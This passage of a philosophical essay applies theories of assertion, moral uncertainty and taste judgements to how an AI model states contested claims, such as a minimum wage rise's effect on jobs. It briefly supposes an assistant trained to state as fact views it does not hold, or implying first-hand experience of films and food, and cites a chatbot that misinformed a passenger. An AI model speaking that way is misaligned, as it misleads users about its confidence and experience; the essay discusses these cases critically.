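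Weiner can explain the lottery case by what you, the listener, will infer. You assume that your friend has something worth telling you, conclude that she has inside information, and so end up misled. Williamson had already argued against explanations of this kind. If the false impression were the only problem, your friend could remove it by adding that she has no inside information, but "Your ticket did not win" remains improper even then. "Your ticket is almost certain not to have won" would also suggest inside information, yet Williamson finds it at worst banal and unkind.

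A further drawback of the truth norm is that a speaker who can't find out whether p is true can't tell whether she is obeying the norm. She has to rely on her evidence, and the norm doesn't specify how much of it she needs.

Douven's 2006 norm addresses this directly by requiring rational credibility. Simion, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, sums up the case for it: it is simpler than the knowledge norm, it fits the linguistic evidence equally well, and it handles cases in which people seem to assert properly on less than knowledge, such as that of the man who mistakes foam for snow. The lottery is a problem for the norm because "Your ticket lost" seems improper to assert, even though it is about as probable as any claim can be. A defender can reply that high probability doesn't suffice for rational credibility, but must then explain what else would make a claim about the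 wage rise credible.

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that a speaker need not believe what she asserts. In one of her cases of "selfless assertion", a devout creationist teaches biology. She recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, but her faith keeps her from believing it. She still tells her pupils that humans evolved from an earlier species, because that is what the evidence shows. She seems to be doing her job well, yet on the usual view knowledge requires belief, so she doesn't know that what she tells them is true.

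Some defenders of the knowledge norm reply that the teacher does know that humans evolved, despite her religious beliefs. McGlynn (2008) raises a separate problem for Lackey, based on Moore's paradox. It may be reasonable for the teacher to believe both that humans evolved and that she doesn't know it. Lackey's norm would then let her assert, "Humans evolved, but I don't know that they did." Lackey therefore adds a second norm, which rules out assertions that the speaker could reasonably expect to mislead.

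Developers could easily train an assistant to make selfless assertions. Suppose an assistant estimates that the wage rise reduced employment, but its training leads it to state as fact the majority view among economists, which is that it didn't. Lackey's norm allows this if the published evidence makes the majority view reasonable, but it isn't honest if honesty means saying what one believes. The assistant can meet both standards by attributing the view: "Most economists who have studied the wage rise think it didn't reduce employment."

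### What the norms permit on the minimum wage

Suppose an assistant has good summaries of the published studies and estimates an 80 percent chance that the last minimum wage rise did not appreciably reduce the number of jobs. A user asks whether the rise eliminated jobs.

| Norm | "No, it didn't." | "It probably didn't." |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Improper, even if it happens to be true | Proper if the assistant knows that the evidence favours it |
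| Truth | Proper if there were no losses, which nobody can confirm | Proper if the evidence does favour it |
| Rational credibility | Proper only if the studies make the claim credible outright, and 80 percent looks low for that | Proper |
| Reasonable belief | Proper only if the studies make outright belief reasonable, whatever the assistant itself believes | Proper |

All four norms permit the hedged reply. Only the truth norm could clearly permit the flat one, and only if that reply happened to be true. An assistant that had no estimate and picked "No" because it sounded decisive would still satisfy the truth norm whenever its guess was right.

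All four also let the assistant state the checkable parts of an answer outright, so it has reason to limit only the part nobody can verify. With moral and aesthetic judgments, it is also unclear whether there is a fact to know at all.

### When informed people keep disagreeing

The table assumes that the studies could at least make a verdict reasonable. Sanford Goldberg, in his 2015 book *Assertion*, sets out a problem that threatens even this. His main example is philosophy, where disagreement is often systematic: it spreads across many connected questions, has able people on each side, and survives long debate. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

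1. When equally informed and able people disagree in this way about p, each of them has strong reason to doubt her own verdict.
2. With that doubt unanswered, she neither knows p nor has a justified belief in it.
3. A speaker may assert p only if she knows it or has a justified belief in it.
4. So none of them may assert her verdict on p.

The conclusion would make much of philosophy improper, along with much of what economists tell each other about minimum wages. Philosophers could accept this. Williamson remarks that people in a lively seminar are relaxed about breaking the rule, much as players in a friendly match let fouls go. He also gives a reason to resist the second step. Knowledge often depends on good judgement, and one person can have better judgement than those she fails to persuade. But an assistant could rely on this only if it had grounds for thinking that it judges labour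 economics better than the labour economists who disagree with it.

Goldberg instead makes the third step more flexible. He thinks that how much support an assertion needs depends on what speaker and hearer mutually believe about the situation, including how much information the hearer needs and how good the available evidence could be. A belief is mutual when both people hold it and each believes that the other does. In a philosophy seminar, everyone realises that certainty about free will is unattainable and that the others realise this too. A speaker there who says "We have no free will" therefore needs less support, roughly enough to be able to defend the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, several other philosophers also let the standard vary. Some hold that different norms apply in different contexts, others that a single norm demands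 more in some contexts than in others.

Suppose an economist tells colleagues at a conference, "The rise didn't cost jobs." They hear it as her position in a running dispute. Later she says the same words to a café owner who is deciding whether to support another rise. He has never heard of the dispute and takes her to be reporting an established finding. Her evidence hasn't changed, but the mutual belief that lowered the standard is missing. On Goldberg's account, her remark to the café owner is therefore improper, even though it was proper at the conference.

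Assistants are usually talking to someone like the café owner, or can't tell whether they are. Goldberg's answer therefore justifies such assertions in academic debate, where people expect disagreement, but doesn't give assistants the same freedom. A general notice that the assistant can make mistakes is a poor substitute for that expectation, because it applies equally to the boiling point of water and doesn't identify this particular dispute. The assistant can create the expectation in one sentence by saying that economists disagree and that what follows is its own reading. Even then, a user may copy the verdict into an email without that sentence.

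A standard that depends on mutual expectations can also be too lax. If the members of a forum all expect rumours from each other, a simple version of the view would make it proper for them to assert rumours. Goldberg partly avoids this problem by considering what hearers need, since people about to act on a rumour need better information than the forum usually provides.

### Assertion as a good guess

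Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that nearly everyone in this debate has set too strict a standard for assertion. They think that a speaker should say what she believes, but that believing something takes much less confidence than philosophers tend to assume. In one of their examples, John is bringing takeaway to dinner, and Liam thinks there is a 55 percent chance that it will be Indian, 25 percent Chinese, 15 percent Thai and 5 percent Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian," and few people would object. In a more extreme case, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks a colleague who will win, the colleague may say that Claire will, although her chance is only one in four.

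They support these examples with evidence about how people elicit and report assertions. The natural way to elicit an assertion about an election is to ask, "What do you think will happen?" If proper assertion required knowledge, it would be strange for a question about mere opinion to so readily get the answer "Joe will win." And when Liam has said that John will bring Indian, we can report that Liam thinks so, but we wouldn't report on that basis alone that he is certain.

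Mandelkern and Dorst also answer Williamson's conversational arguments. Suppose Liam first says he doesn't know what John will bring. When pressed for what he thinks, he says, "He'll get Indian." It would then be absurd to reply, "How do you know?", though his assertion was fine.

Moore's paradox arises even when a speaker is allowed to guess. In one example, a game-show contestant admits that she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. The host makes her guess, and she says, wrongly, that it started in 1760 (the usual date is 1756). Each statement is acceptable by itself, but "It started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" still sounds wrong. A lack of permission to assert the date can't explain this, because she had permission. "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" sounds bad too, though hardly anyone thinks that speakers must rule out the tiniest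 chance before asserting something.

They tentatively explain this by proposing that speakers must act as if they were absolutely certain while making an assertion, even if they admit their doubts in the next sentence. They call this "Epistemic Posturing" and concede that they don't know why such a norm would exist.

Why should a claim with a 25 percent chance of being true ever be worth asserting? Mandelkern and Dorst answer that speakers want to be accurate but also informative, and that these aims conflict. "He'll bring something" is certain and useless. In a companion paper, *Good Guesses*, they give a formula for the trade. Divide the question into its possible complete answers. A guess is then worth its probability multiplied by J raised to the power of the share of those answers that it rules out. J is 1 for a speaker who cares only about being right, and it rises with the value of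 being specific. Applied to Liam's four possibilities, the formula gives these results:

| Guess | Probability | Share of answers ruled out | Best guess when J is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four cuisines | 100% | 0 | below about 1.2 |
| Anything but Italian | 95% | 1/4 | about 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Indian or Chinese | 80% | 1/2 | about 2.0 to 4.5 |
| Indian | 55% | 3/4 | above about 4.5 |

On this account, what Liam should say depends on both his evidence and how much his listener values a specific answer, which the two of them can negotiate. Someone who has to choose the wine may prefer "Indian", while someone with a severe allergy to a Thai ingredient needs to hear that Thai is possible.

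This is a useful correction to the reply "nobody can know", which is equivalent to saying that John will bring something. But it is a weak defence of flat verdicts from an assistant, because the user sees only a guess stated as if it were certain, and neither the 55 percent nor the value of J behind it. Mandelkern and Dorst discuss someone who urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open. A speaker who isn't sure should say "I think it's open", because "It's open" lets the listener suppose that the speaker knows. Many people who ask assistants about their health, job or savings are in a similar position. Even where a bare guess would be a proper assertion, honesty also requires saying how confident one is.

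### Predictions and hedges

Predictions are the most common examples of proper assertion without knowledge. Defenders of the knowledge norm can treat predicting as a separate speech act with a weaker norm. A sports fan who says "They'll win on Saturday" would then be predicting, not asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst object that guesses about the past behave the same way. After the polls close but before anyone has counted the votes, people argue about who won just as they argued the day before about who would win. Mandelkern and Dorst also ask for a way to separate assertions from predictions that doesn't assume that assertions have the stricter norm.

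Defenders of the knowledge norm can point out that if Weiner's captain said "I don't know that the French will wait, but they will," it would sound as bad as any other Moorean sentence, whereas "I don't know, but my prediction is that they will" sounds fine. This suggests that the flat prediction implies that the captain knows, and that adding "my prediction is" removes the implication. Professional forecasters avoid the problem by giving a probability instead.

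The words "my prediction is" are a hedge. Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk's *Hedged Assertion* (2020) criticizes philosophers for concentrating on flat statements and neglecting hedged ones. "The rise probably didn't cost jobs" has two main readings. The speaker may be claiming, with less than full commitment, that the rise cost no jobs. Or she may be fully asserting a different claim, about the evidence or her own state of mind. The second reading suits the knowledge norm well, because she can know what the evidence supports without knowing whether the rise cost jobs.

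Mandelkern and Dorst give two reasons to doubt that "Joe will win", as a reply to "What do you think will happen?", is short for "I think Joe will win". First, "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" is acceptable and "Joe will win, but I don't know" isn't, so the two sentences can't mean the same. Second, if someone asks what Mark thinks will happen, "Joe will win" doesn't work as a short form of "Mark thinks Joe will win".

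An assistant therefore can't count on an unspoken "I think" and has to write any hedge it wants credit for. Whether readers understand the hedge as intended is a separate, empirical question. When the readers are strangers, advocates of strong norms want the hedge because the assistant doesn't know, and advocates of weak norms also have reason to want it, because readers may otherwise think the assistant does know.

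### What ordinary speakers judge

All these arguments rely on how remarks sound to philosophers. Experimenters have asked other people how such remarks sound, and the results conflict. Turri reviews findings from several sciences in *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion* and concludes that knowledge is a central norm of assertion.

In one of Turri's vignettes, Maria owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A friend asks whether she has a certain model, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that she does have the watch, and others that this is one of the inventory's rare errors. They then say whether she should tell her friend that she has it. In six studies of this general kind, which Turri published in 2013, nearly everyone thought that a speaker with good evidence should make a true assertion, but most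 thought that she should not make a false one, even though her evidence was just as good. This counts against any norm on which whether someone should assert something depends only on their evidence.

Markus Kneer reached the opposite conclusion in four experiments published in 2018. Whether the speaker knew the claim to be true was a poor predictor of participants' judgements, and they often accepted false assertions from speakers with good reasons. In his 2021 study of 1,091 people in the United States, Germany and Japan, participants in each country tended to accept claims that the speaker didn't know to be true, and even false ones, if she had good reason to believe them.

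Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann (2021) traced much of the conflict to the word "should". If you have just read that Maria doesn't own the watch, you may answer that she shouldn't say she does, meaning only that it would turn out badly. In the same sense, a traveller shouldn't board a train that is going to break down, although he breaks no rule by doing so. They found that many participants understood the question this way. When the question was more clearly about what a speaker is permitted to say, the answers favoured norms that allow reasonable falsehoods.

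I find this diagnosis persuasive, but it settles less about uncheckable questions than it might seem to. The experiments depend on telling participants whether the claim is true. Nobody can do this for the effect of a real minimum wage rise, so a listener can judge only the speaker's evidence and how she presented it. For these questions, the requirement that both sets of results support is that the speaker have good evidence.

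### Does an AI system assert anything?

The argument so far has treated an assistant as a speaker, but some philosophers deny that it is one. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the thesis that current chatbots make assertions, but also find the objections weighty. Chatbots answer questions in declarative sentences and users rely on the answers, but it is unclear whether a chatbot has beliefs to express or can take responsibility for what it produces.

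Butlin and Viebahn (2025) make the second concern precise in *AI Assertion*. They set two requirements for a system to make assertions: its outputs must have the function of describing the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They include sanctions because assertion is a social practice whose norms people maintain by penalising those who break them. A friend who keeps making things up, for example, loses our trust and minds losing it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that the model still can't be sanctioned in the relevant way.

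Even if the system asserts nothing, an unfounded claim about the wage rise may be somebody's assertion. Butlin and Viebahn discuss proxy assertions, which people make through an AI system, somewhat as a company speaks through a press officer. A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach to liability in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for what appeared on its website.

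The proxy view fits that case well, because the airline had a policy on fares and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. It fits the wage question less well. The company behind a general assistant may have no view on the minimum wage, and none of its staff will have read the reply before the user does. If the reply is the company's assertion, the company has broken the knowledge norm by asserting something it never considered. It seems more accurate to hold the company answerable for its conduct, either in training and selling a system that states contested claims flatly or in failing to test whether it does.

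*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a different objection to handing everything over to a proxy. It argues that users can't make sense of their conversations without attributing the statements to the chatbot itself. We can then either broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots or conclude that their output isn't real speech, in which case we lack words for what they do. Miller (2023), in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, goes further, arguing that if language models can make real scientific contributions, then they can use language, be systematically wrong and be held responsible for their errors.

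Holding a model responsible seems to achieve little on its own. Users can stop trusting it, and developers can retrain or withdraw it, but it can't compensate a café owner who made a bad decision relying on its answer. Calling the model an asserter therefore lets the user criticize it but gives her no remedy, and the developer should still be held responsible.

Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how children learn to assert. A toddler who says "Doggy gone" is doing something like asserting before she can fully answer for what she says. Adults still correct her, which helps teach her the practice. If chatbots are at a comparable stage, users can sensibly ask an assistant "How do you know?" and complain when it has no answer. The people who train and deploy the assistant remain responsible for making sure that it has an answer, or that it hedges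 when it doesn't.

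## Can a moral or aesthetic judgement be honest, true or calibrated?

An assistant that says a wage rise "probably didn't reduce employment" is expressing uncertainty about a fact, even if nobody ever establishes whether it did. The questions "Is eating meat wrong?" and "Is this poem good?" may not be about facts. If they aren't, it is unclear what an assistant would have to get right to answer truthfully, or what it could be 70 percent confident of.

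Philosophers have four main views of moral claims. Realists think there is a fact about whether eating meat is wrong, and that it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Error theorists think people who make moral claims are trying to describe facts of this kind, but that no such facts exist, so all the claims are false. Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a person's or a culture's. Expressivists think someone who calls eating meat wrong is voicing disapproval, not describing anything.

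| View | "Eating meat is wrong" is true if | A speaker says it sincerely if | A reply that would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Eating meat is in fact wrong | She believes that it is | "It's wrong", in the tone of an established finding |
| Error theory | Never | She believes it, which an error theorist doesn't | "It isn't wrong", which users will hear as permission |
| Relativism | The relevant standard condemns it | She believes that the standard condemns it | "It's wrong", with no hint of whose standard she is using |
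| Expressivism | On the simplest version, it is neither true nor false | She disapproves of eating meat, or thinks she does | "Research shows that it's wrong", which presents an attitude as a discovery |

The table also works for the poem if we replace "wrong" with "good" and disapproval with admiration. A person can take different views of the two questions, and many people are realists about cruelty but relativists about poetry.

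According to error theory, nothing has any moral status, so "Eating meat is permissible" is as false as "Eating meat is wrong". "Eating meat isn't wrong" is true, but only in the sense that torturing someone isn't wrong either. An assistant that accepted error theory would have to explain this to avoid misleading people with a true sentence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that expressivists and their allies agree with error theorists that there are no moral facts, but don't conclude that moral statements are false, because they don't think the statements are meant to describe such facts. Some expressivists, known as quasi-realists, do call moral claims true, but they mean little more by "It's true that eating meat is wrong" than "Eating meat is wrong".

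For an expressivist, honesty depends mainly on sincerity. "I disapprove of eating meat" reports an attitude and is true if the speaker has it. "Eating meat is wrong" is supposed to express the attitude without reporting it. Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A Problem for Expressivism*, doubt that expressivists can maintain this distinction. A sincere speaker won't call something wrong unless she believes she disapproves of it. By convention, they argue, her sentence therefore expresses that belief and is true whenever the belief is. Ridge (1999) replies that "Have you stopped smoking?" expresses the belief that the listener has smoked, yet nobody thinks the question is true or false. He adds that "I approve of X" is not an ethical judgement, since someone can admit to approving of something and still wonder whether it is good.

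People can be wrong about their own attitudes. A woman who tells her friends that eating meat is wrong may discover at a barbecue that she doesn't mind it. Her earlier remark still seems sincere, because she believed she had the attitude she took her words to express. An assistant may have no attitudes of approval or disapproval. If so, on this view, its unqualified statement that eating meat is wrong would give a false impression of the assistant, even if it had summarised the evidence about pigs well.

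This worry is only as strong as the case for expressivism. *Expressivism and Moore’s Paradox* argues against the view by comparing moral claims with ordinary assertions. "It's raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, and is a version of Moore's paradox. If moral claims expressed disapproval the way ordinary assertions express belief, "Eating meat is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound just as absurd, but it arguably sounds more like someone admitting a weakness.

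### Disagreement in which nobody is mistaken

Olivia thinks that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, asks whether both could be free of error. He calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to prove that this never happens:

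1. Suppose Matisse is better. Then Felicity believes something untrue.
2. Suppose he isn't. Then Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Realists can accept the conclusion but soften it by saying that Olivia and Felicity may both have weighed the evidence properly, even though one of them ended up with a false belief. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the kind of faultlessness we find in matters of taste is compatible with realism, and *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends a similar position about morality. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead someone to a false belief. He thinks that if neither woman overlooked anything, the one who got it wrong should at least have been more cautious.

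A simple relativist can say that Olivia's claim means "I prefer Matisse" and Felicity's means "I prefer Picasso". Both claims are then true, but the two women no longer disagree. *Relativism and Disagreement* makes the same objection using apples: if "delicious" means "tastes good to me", someone who says that apples aren't delicious doesn't contradict someone who says they are. Kölbel adds an example about changing one's mind. On Monday he believes that Matisse is better and that he prefers Matisse. After a day of looking at paintings, he thinks that the first belief was false but the second was true, because he did prefer Matisse on Monday. This would make no sense if the two beliefs had the same content.

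Kölbel's own solution revises the third step. He treats truth as relative to a perspective, which assigns a truth value to every claim. On his view, people make a mistake when they believe something that isn't true in their own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can therefore hold contradictory beliefs without either being at fault. Some taste judgements are still mistaken, such as one based on a faulty memory of the painting.

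MacFarlane (2005), in *Making sense of relative truth*, develops a related idea called assessment sensitivity. The truth of "I am hungry" depends on who says it and when. The truth of an assessment-sensitive claim also depends on the situation of the person assessing it. If "This poem is good" is such a claim, an assistant's reply can be true as assessed by a reader who loves plain language and untrue as assessed by one who loves ornament. An evaluator who scored the assistant's truthfulness on such questions would mostly be measuring how far it shared her taste.

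Treating every evaluative question like this would be a mistake. Kölbel agrees with the philosopher Huw Price that people argue, and so learn from each other, largely because they assume that one of them must be wrong. He thinks we are right to drop this assumption when we disagree about ice cream and to keep it when we disagree about how many chairs are in a room. A disagreement about eating meat seems closer to the one about chairs, because someone who thinks that eating meat inflicts terrible suffering for a trivial pleasure rarely regards her opponents as faultless.

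### What could "70 percent confident that it is wrong" mean?

For a realist, the chance that a moral judgement is true is a probability like any other. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance that eating meat is wrong should give a 30 percent chance that it isn't. As with the wage rise, though, no outcomes will ever show how well calibrated such numbers are.

Suppose an assistant gives a 20 percent chance to error theory, the view that nothing is right or wrong. If there are moral facts, it thinks there is an 87.5 percent chance that eating meat is wrong. Its overall probability that eating meat is wrong is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 percent. The remaining 30 percent consists of a 10 percent chance that eating meat is permissible and a 20 percent chance that nothing is right or wrong. The assistant would therefore misstate its view if it told a user that there is a 30 percent chance that eating meat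 is fine.

A relativist can be 70 percent confident that a given standard condemns eating meat. She may be unsure how much pigs suffer or how the standard applies to animals. The 70 percent does not measure her confidence that the standard is the right one.

Expressivists have more trouble with the number. Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, which first appeared in 2002, distinguishes three ways in which moral judgements vary:

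- Certitude is how confident someone is in the judgement.
- Importance is how good or bad she judges the thing to be.
- Robustness is how well her confidence survives new information and reflection.

Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, illustrates the difference between certitude and importance. He is as sure that lying is wrong as he is that torturing an innocent person is wrong, yet he considers torture far worse. A belief can capture this difference because confidence is a feature of the belief, while the degree of wrongness is part of what is believed. Smith argues that desires vary only in strength and in stability over time. Stability can account for robustness, but that leaves only strength to represent certitude and importance. It can't represent both, because someone may be sure that eating eggs is slightly wrong and unsure whether eating pork is monstrous.

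The distinction between strength of feeling and confidence matters for honesty even if expressivism is false. A speaker who reports 95 percent confidence because the thought of a slaughterhouse horrifies her has reported how strongly she feels, not how likely she thinks she is to be right.

Defenders of expressivism have tried several ways to explain how we can be more or less confident in a moral judgement. One is to add a second desire, so that the strength of my desire not to eat meat represents how important I think it is, and the strength of my desire to have that desire represents how confident I am. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this assignment is arbitrary, since the two desires could just as well swap roles. Confidence also has a maximum of 100 percent, while desire has no obvious upper limit. And if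 a demon threatened my family unless I desired to keep my promises, I would strongly want to have that desire without becoming any more confident that keeping promises matters.

Another approach is to add a belief. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, suggests that to wonder whether something is wrong is to wonder what an improved version of oneself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would want. Certitude is then confidence about what that self would want, and importance is the strength of its desire. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, proposes much the same with an ideal adviser in place of the improved self. MacAskill and colleagues reply that doubt about what such a figure would want is not the same as moral doubt. I could be certain that a clever, fully informed version of me would give up meat and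 still wonder whether that makes eating it wrong.

Ridge later tried to account for this further doubt by making confidence depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the adviser, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues show that this has absurd results. Falling in love, or simply wanting ice cream more than before, would lower your moral confidence because your other desires would be stronger. Measuring the desire's absolute strength is no better, because depression that only reduced your motivation could then count as a loss of moral conviction.

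In *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, Sepielli (2012) uses an attitude called "being for" to separate how sure someone is that an act is wrong from how serious they think the wrong is. Being fairly sure that eating factory-farmed chicken is a minor wrong means being strongly in favour of blaming people mildly for it. Being unsure whether it is a major wrong means being weakly in favour of blaming them severely. MacAskill and colleagues object that depression could weaken the attitude of being for as well. They also ask what it would mean for a belief that 2 + 2 = 4 to be stronger than an attitude in favour of blame, since people easily say they are surer of arithmetic than of ethics.

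Makins thinks Smith has overlooked a feature of ordinary desires. Since the 1970s, some psychologists have measured people's positive and negative attitudes to a thing separately, and have found that people can feel strongly both ways. Makins proposes that moral doubt is ambivalence of this kind. This describes many people's feelings about meat well, but people can be ambivalent without being in doubt. A vet who puts down a suffering dog may feel deeply torn while being certain she is doing the right thing.

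Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, gives up his earlier theory and rejects the demand for more structure. On a widely held view, a person's confidence in a claim shows in the bets she would accept on it, and expressivists can say the same about moral claims. Ridge counts as a bet any choice in which a person believes that something she cares about depends on whether the claim is true. This includes choices that depend on moral claims, even though nobody could settle a conventional bet on them. Suppose a diner who cares about acting rightly is 70 percent confident that eating meat is wrong. If doing wrong would mean losing 10 units of whatever she values, she should give up meat if she would lose less than 7 units by doing so.

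A single choice can't separate confidence from importance. A diner who is 35 percent confident and would lose 20 units by doing wrong should also be willing to give up to 7. To tell the two apart, we would need to consider other choices. Ridge discusses one between a guaranteed 500 dollars and a gamble that pays 1,000 dollars if lying is wrong and 100 if it isn't. If each dollar is worth the same to her, she should gamble when her confidence that lying is wrong exceeds 44 percent. Ridge concedes that it is unclear what having such a preference would be, and that the betting account faces other problems, but he argues that realists face them too.

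This seems the best of the replies, since it treats moral confidence like confidence about anything else. MacAskill and colleagues still think uncertainty is far easier to explain if moral judgements are beliefs. In either case, a moral probability makes most sense for someone whose choices depend on it. An assistant never eats or pays for dinner, so it is less clear what it would be staking.

### Four reports that an assistant can give

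Whatever the right view of morality, an assistant that says "70 percent" should make clear what the number measures. The following figures are invented:

| Report | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own verdict | "I think eating meat is wrong." | Only by comparing it with the assistant's other replies |
| Its credence, or degree of confidence, in a moral claim | "I'd put the chance that eating meat is wrong at 70 percent." | The same, and by testing whether its probabilities fit together |
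| The spread of opinion in a named group | "Of 200 moral philosophers surveyed, 90 said it is wrong, 80 said it isn't and 30 were undecided." | Read the survey |
| What follows from a stated standard | "If it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a minor pleasure, buying this chicken is wrong." | Examine the reasoning and the facts about the farm |

An assistant can mislead the user by presenting one of these numbers as another, even if each has a real source. An unexplained "about 70 percent" may sound like a survey result, although only 45 percent of these philosophers think that eating meat is wrong. Presenting the survey result as a probability is just as bad. Suppose our diner counts eating meat as a loss of 10 units if it is wrong, and giving it up as a loss of 6. If she is told the probability that it is wrong is 70 percent, her expected loss from eating meat is 7 units, so she should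 stop. If she is told 45 percent, the expected loss is 4.5 units, so she should carry on.

How much a spread of opinion should affect confidence depends partly on which of the four views is right. For a realist, a near-even split among competent judges is some evidence that the question is hard. But according to *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision*, learning of a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to reconsider. A critic could then be certain that a poem is good by her own standards, even though half of its readers dislike it. An assistant that described that split as "a 50 percent chance that the poem is good" would be reporting an uncertainty that nobody has.

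An assistant that presents a conditional conclusion as a verdict hides its doubt about the standard. Suppose the assistant is 50 percent confident in the standard that causing severe suffering for a minor pleasure is wrong, and certain that buying the chicken is wrong if that standard is correct. If the standard is mistaken, the assistant thinks there is a 40 percent chance that buying the chicken is wrong for some other reason. Its overall confidence that buying the chicken is wrong is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.4), or 70 percent. If it says "It's wrong, because it causes severe suffering for a minor pleasure," it sounds certain of the verdict, when it is certain only of what follows from the standard.

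An assistant can also express its own verdict by reporting other people's. In the invented survey, 90 philosophers think eating meat is wrong and 80 think it isn't, so it is true that "many philosophers" hold each view. An assistant that mentions only the first view has given its opinion without admitting it.

Whether a poem meets a given standard can be very easy to check. A user who wants a Shakespearean sonnet can count the lines and find 15 instead of 14. Whether the extra line spoils the poem is a separate question, and an assistant that answers it is giving its own verdict or someone else's.

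### Calling a film moving without having seen it

Someone who judges art or food usually also implies that she has experienced it herself. Calling a film moving, for example, suggests that the speaker has seen it. Linguists call this the acquaintance inference. In *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste*, Ninan (2020) gives the example of a speaker who says that the carrot cake is delicious, which normally implies that she has tasted it and isn't just repeating what others told her.

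A negative verdict also suggests first-hand experience. Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, points out that "The lobster rolls are not tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried them. Most conversational hints disappear when the sentence is negated. "There's a petrol station around the corner" suggests that the station is open, but "There's no petrol station around the corner" doesn't. An assistant therefore can't avoid giving a false impression of experience just by being critical.

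One explanation is that speakers should say only what they have adequate evidence for, and that only tasting a cake gives adequate evidence that it is delicious. Ninan, who earlier proposed a similar account, discusses problems with it. He also notes that the inference arises outside value judgements, since "The soup tastes like it contains saffron" suggests that the speaker has tasted the soup.

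Some expressions, which Anand and Korotkova call "obviators" in *Acquaintance content and obviation*, remove the suggestion that the speaker has first-hand experience. "The film must be moving" implies that the speaker is relying on indirect evidence, so an assistant that has read only reviews can say it honestly. "Most reviewers found it moving" is better because it identifies who had the experience and the user can check it.

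The poem is a less clear case. People usually get to know a poem by reading it, and the assistant has the entire text. It can point out that the metre breaks down in the third stanza without pretending to have had an experience. But "The ending moved me" reports a response it may not have had. In his version of relativism, Kölbel suggests that a person's perspective on taste may depend on her emotional responses. If an assistant has none, it may have no perspective of its own from which a poem could be good. It could still predict how certain kinds of readers will respond, as long as it presents this as a prediction about them.

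### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Saying "eating meat is wrong" doesn't suggest that the speaker has eaten meat. The usual worry about moral testimony, which means telling someone what is right or wrong and expecting her to believe it, concerns the listener. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) makes an influential case against relying on such testimony. In one of its examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises ethical questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor believes it because the friend is usually reliable.

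Even if the friend is right, Eleanor lacks what Hills calls moral understanding. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises this as the ability to explain why things are right or wrong, follow other people's explanations and reach one's own moral conclusions. Eleanor can't explain why eating meat is wrong, so she may not know what to think about leather or eggs. Her action may also deserve less credit. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* connects this concern to Kant, who thought people should do their duty because it is their duty. Eleanor does not meet that standard if she gives up meat only because she was told to. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys other possible explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on and that relying on testimony damages one's character.

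*Testimony and moral understanding (2013)*, a blog post replying to Hills, accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, not understanding, but argues that this makes relying on it less than ideal, not bad. Eleanor wouldn't understand more by ignoring a reliable friend, the post argues. She can act on the advice tonight and think about the reasons tomorrow. Other defenders of deference add that it can keep people from doing wrong.

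Hills's account is fairly favourable to an assistant that gives reasons. If understanding consists in following explanations and drawing conclusions, an assistant that has never visited a farm can help Eleanor gain it by setting out the arguments about suffering and the best replies to them. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that this account leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. On that view, an assistant that has read many descriptions of slaughterhouses may still lack something that a person who has worked in one has. If so, it should tell Eleanor that its knowledge is second-hand and pass on what such workers report.

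The blog post's defence of testimony also assumes that the listener can know that her source is reliable. Eleanor has years of evidence about her friend, such as whether the friend keeps promises and notices when other people are hurt. A user has much less evidence about an assistant, and there is no answer key for checking its moral judgements. She has better grounds for accepting an argument she can examine than a verdict alone.

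## What do forecasters' rules require of a prediction?

Unlike an answer to "Is eating meat wrong?", a prediction about whether there will be a recession next year can be checked within a year or two. Forecasters have used this advantage to work out rules for stating a prediction honestly before its outcome is known. The rules start from a scoring method under which forecasters do best by reporting exactly what they believe.
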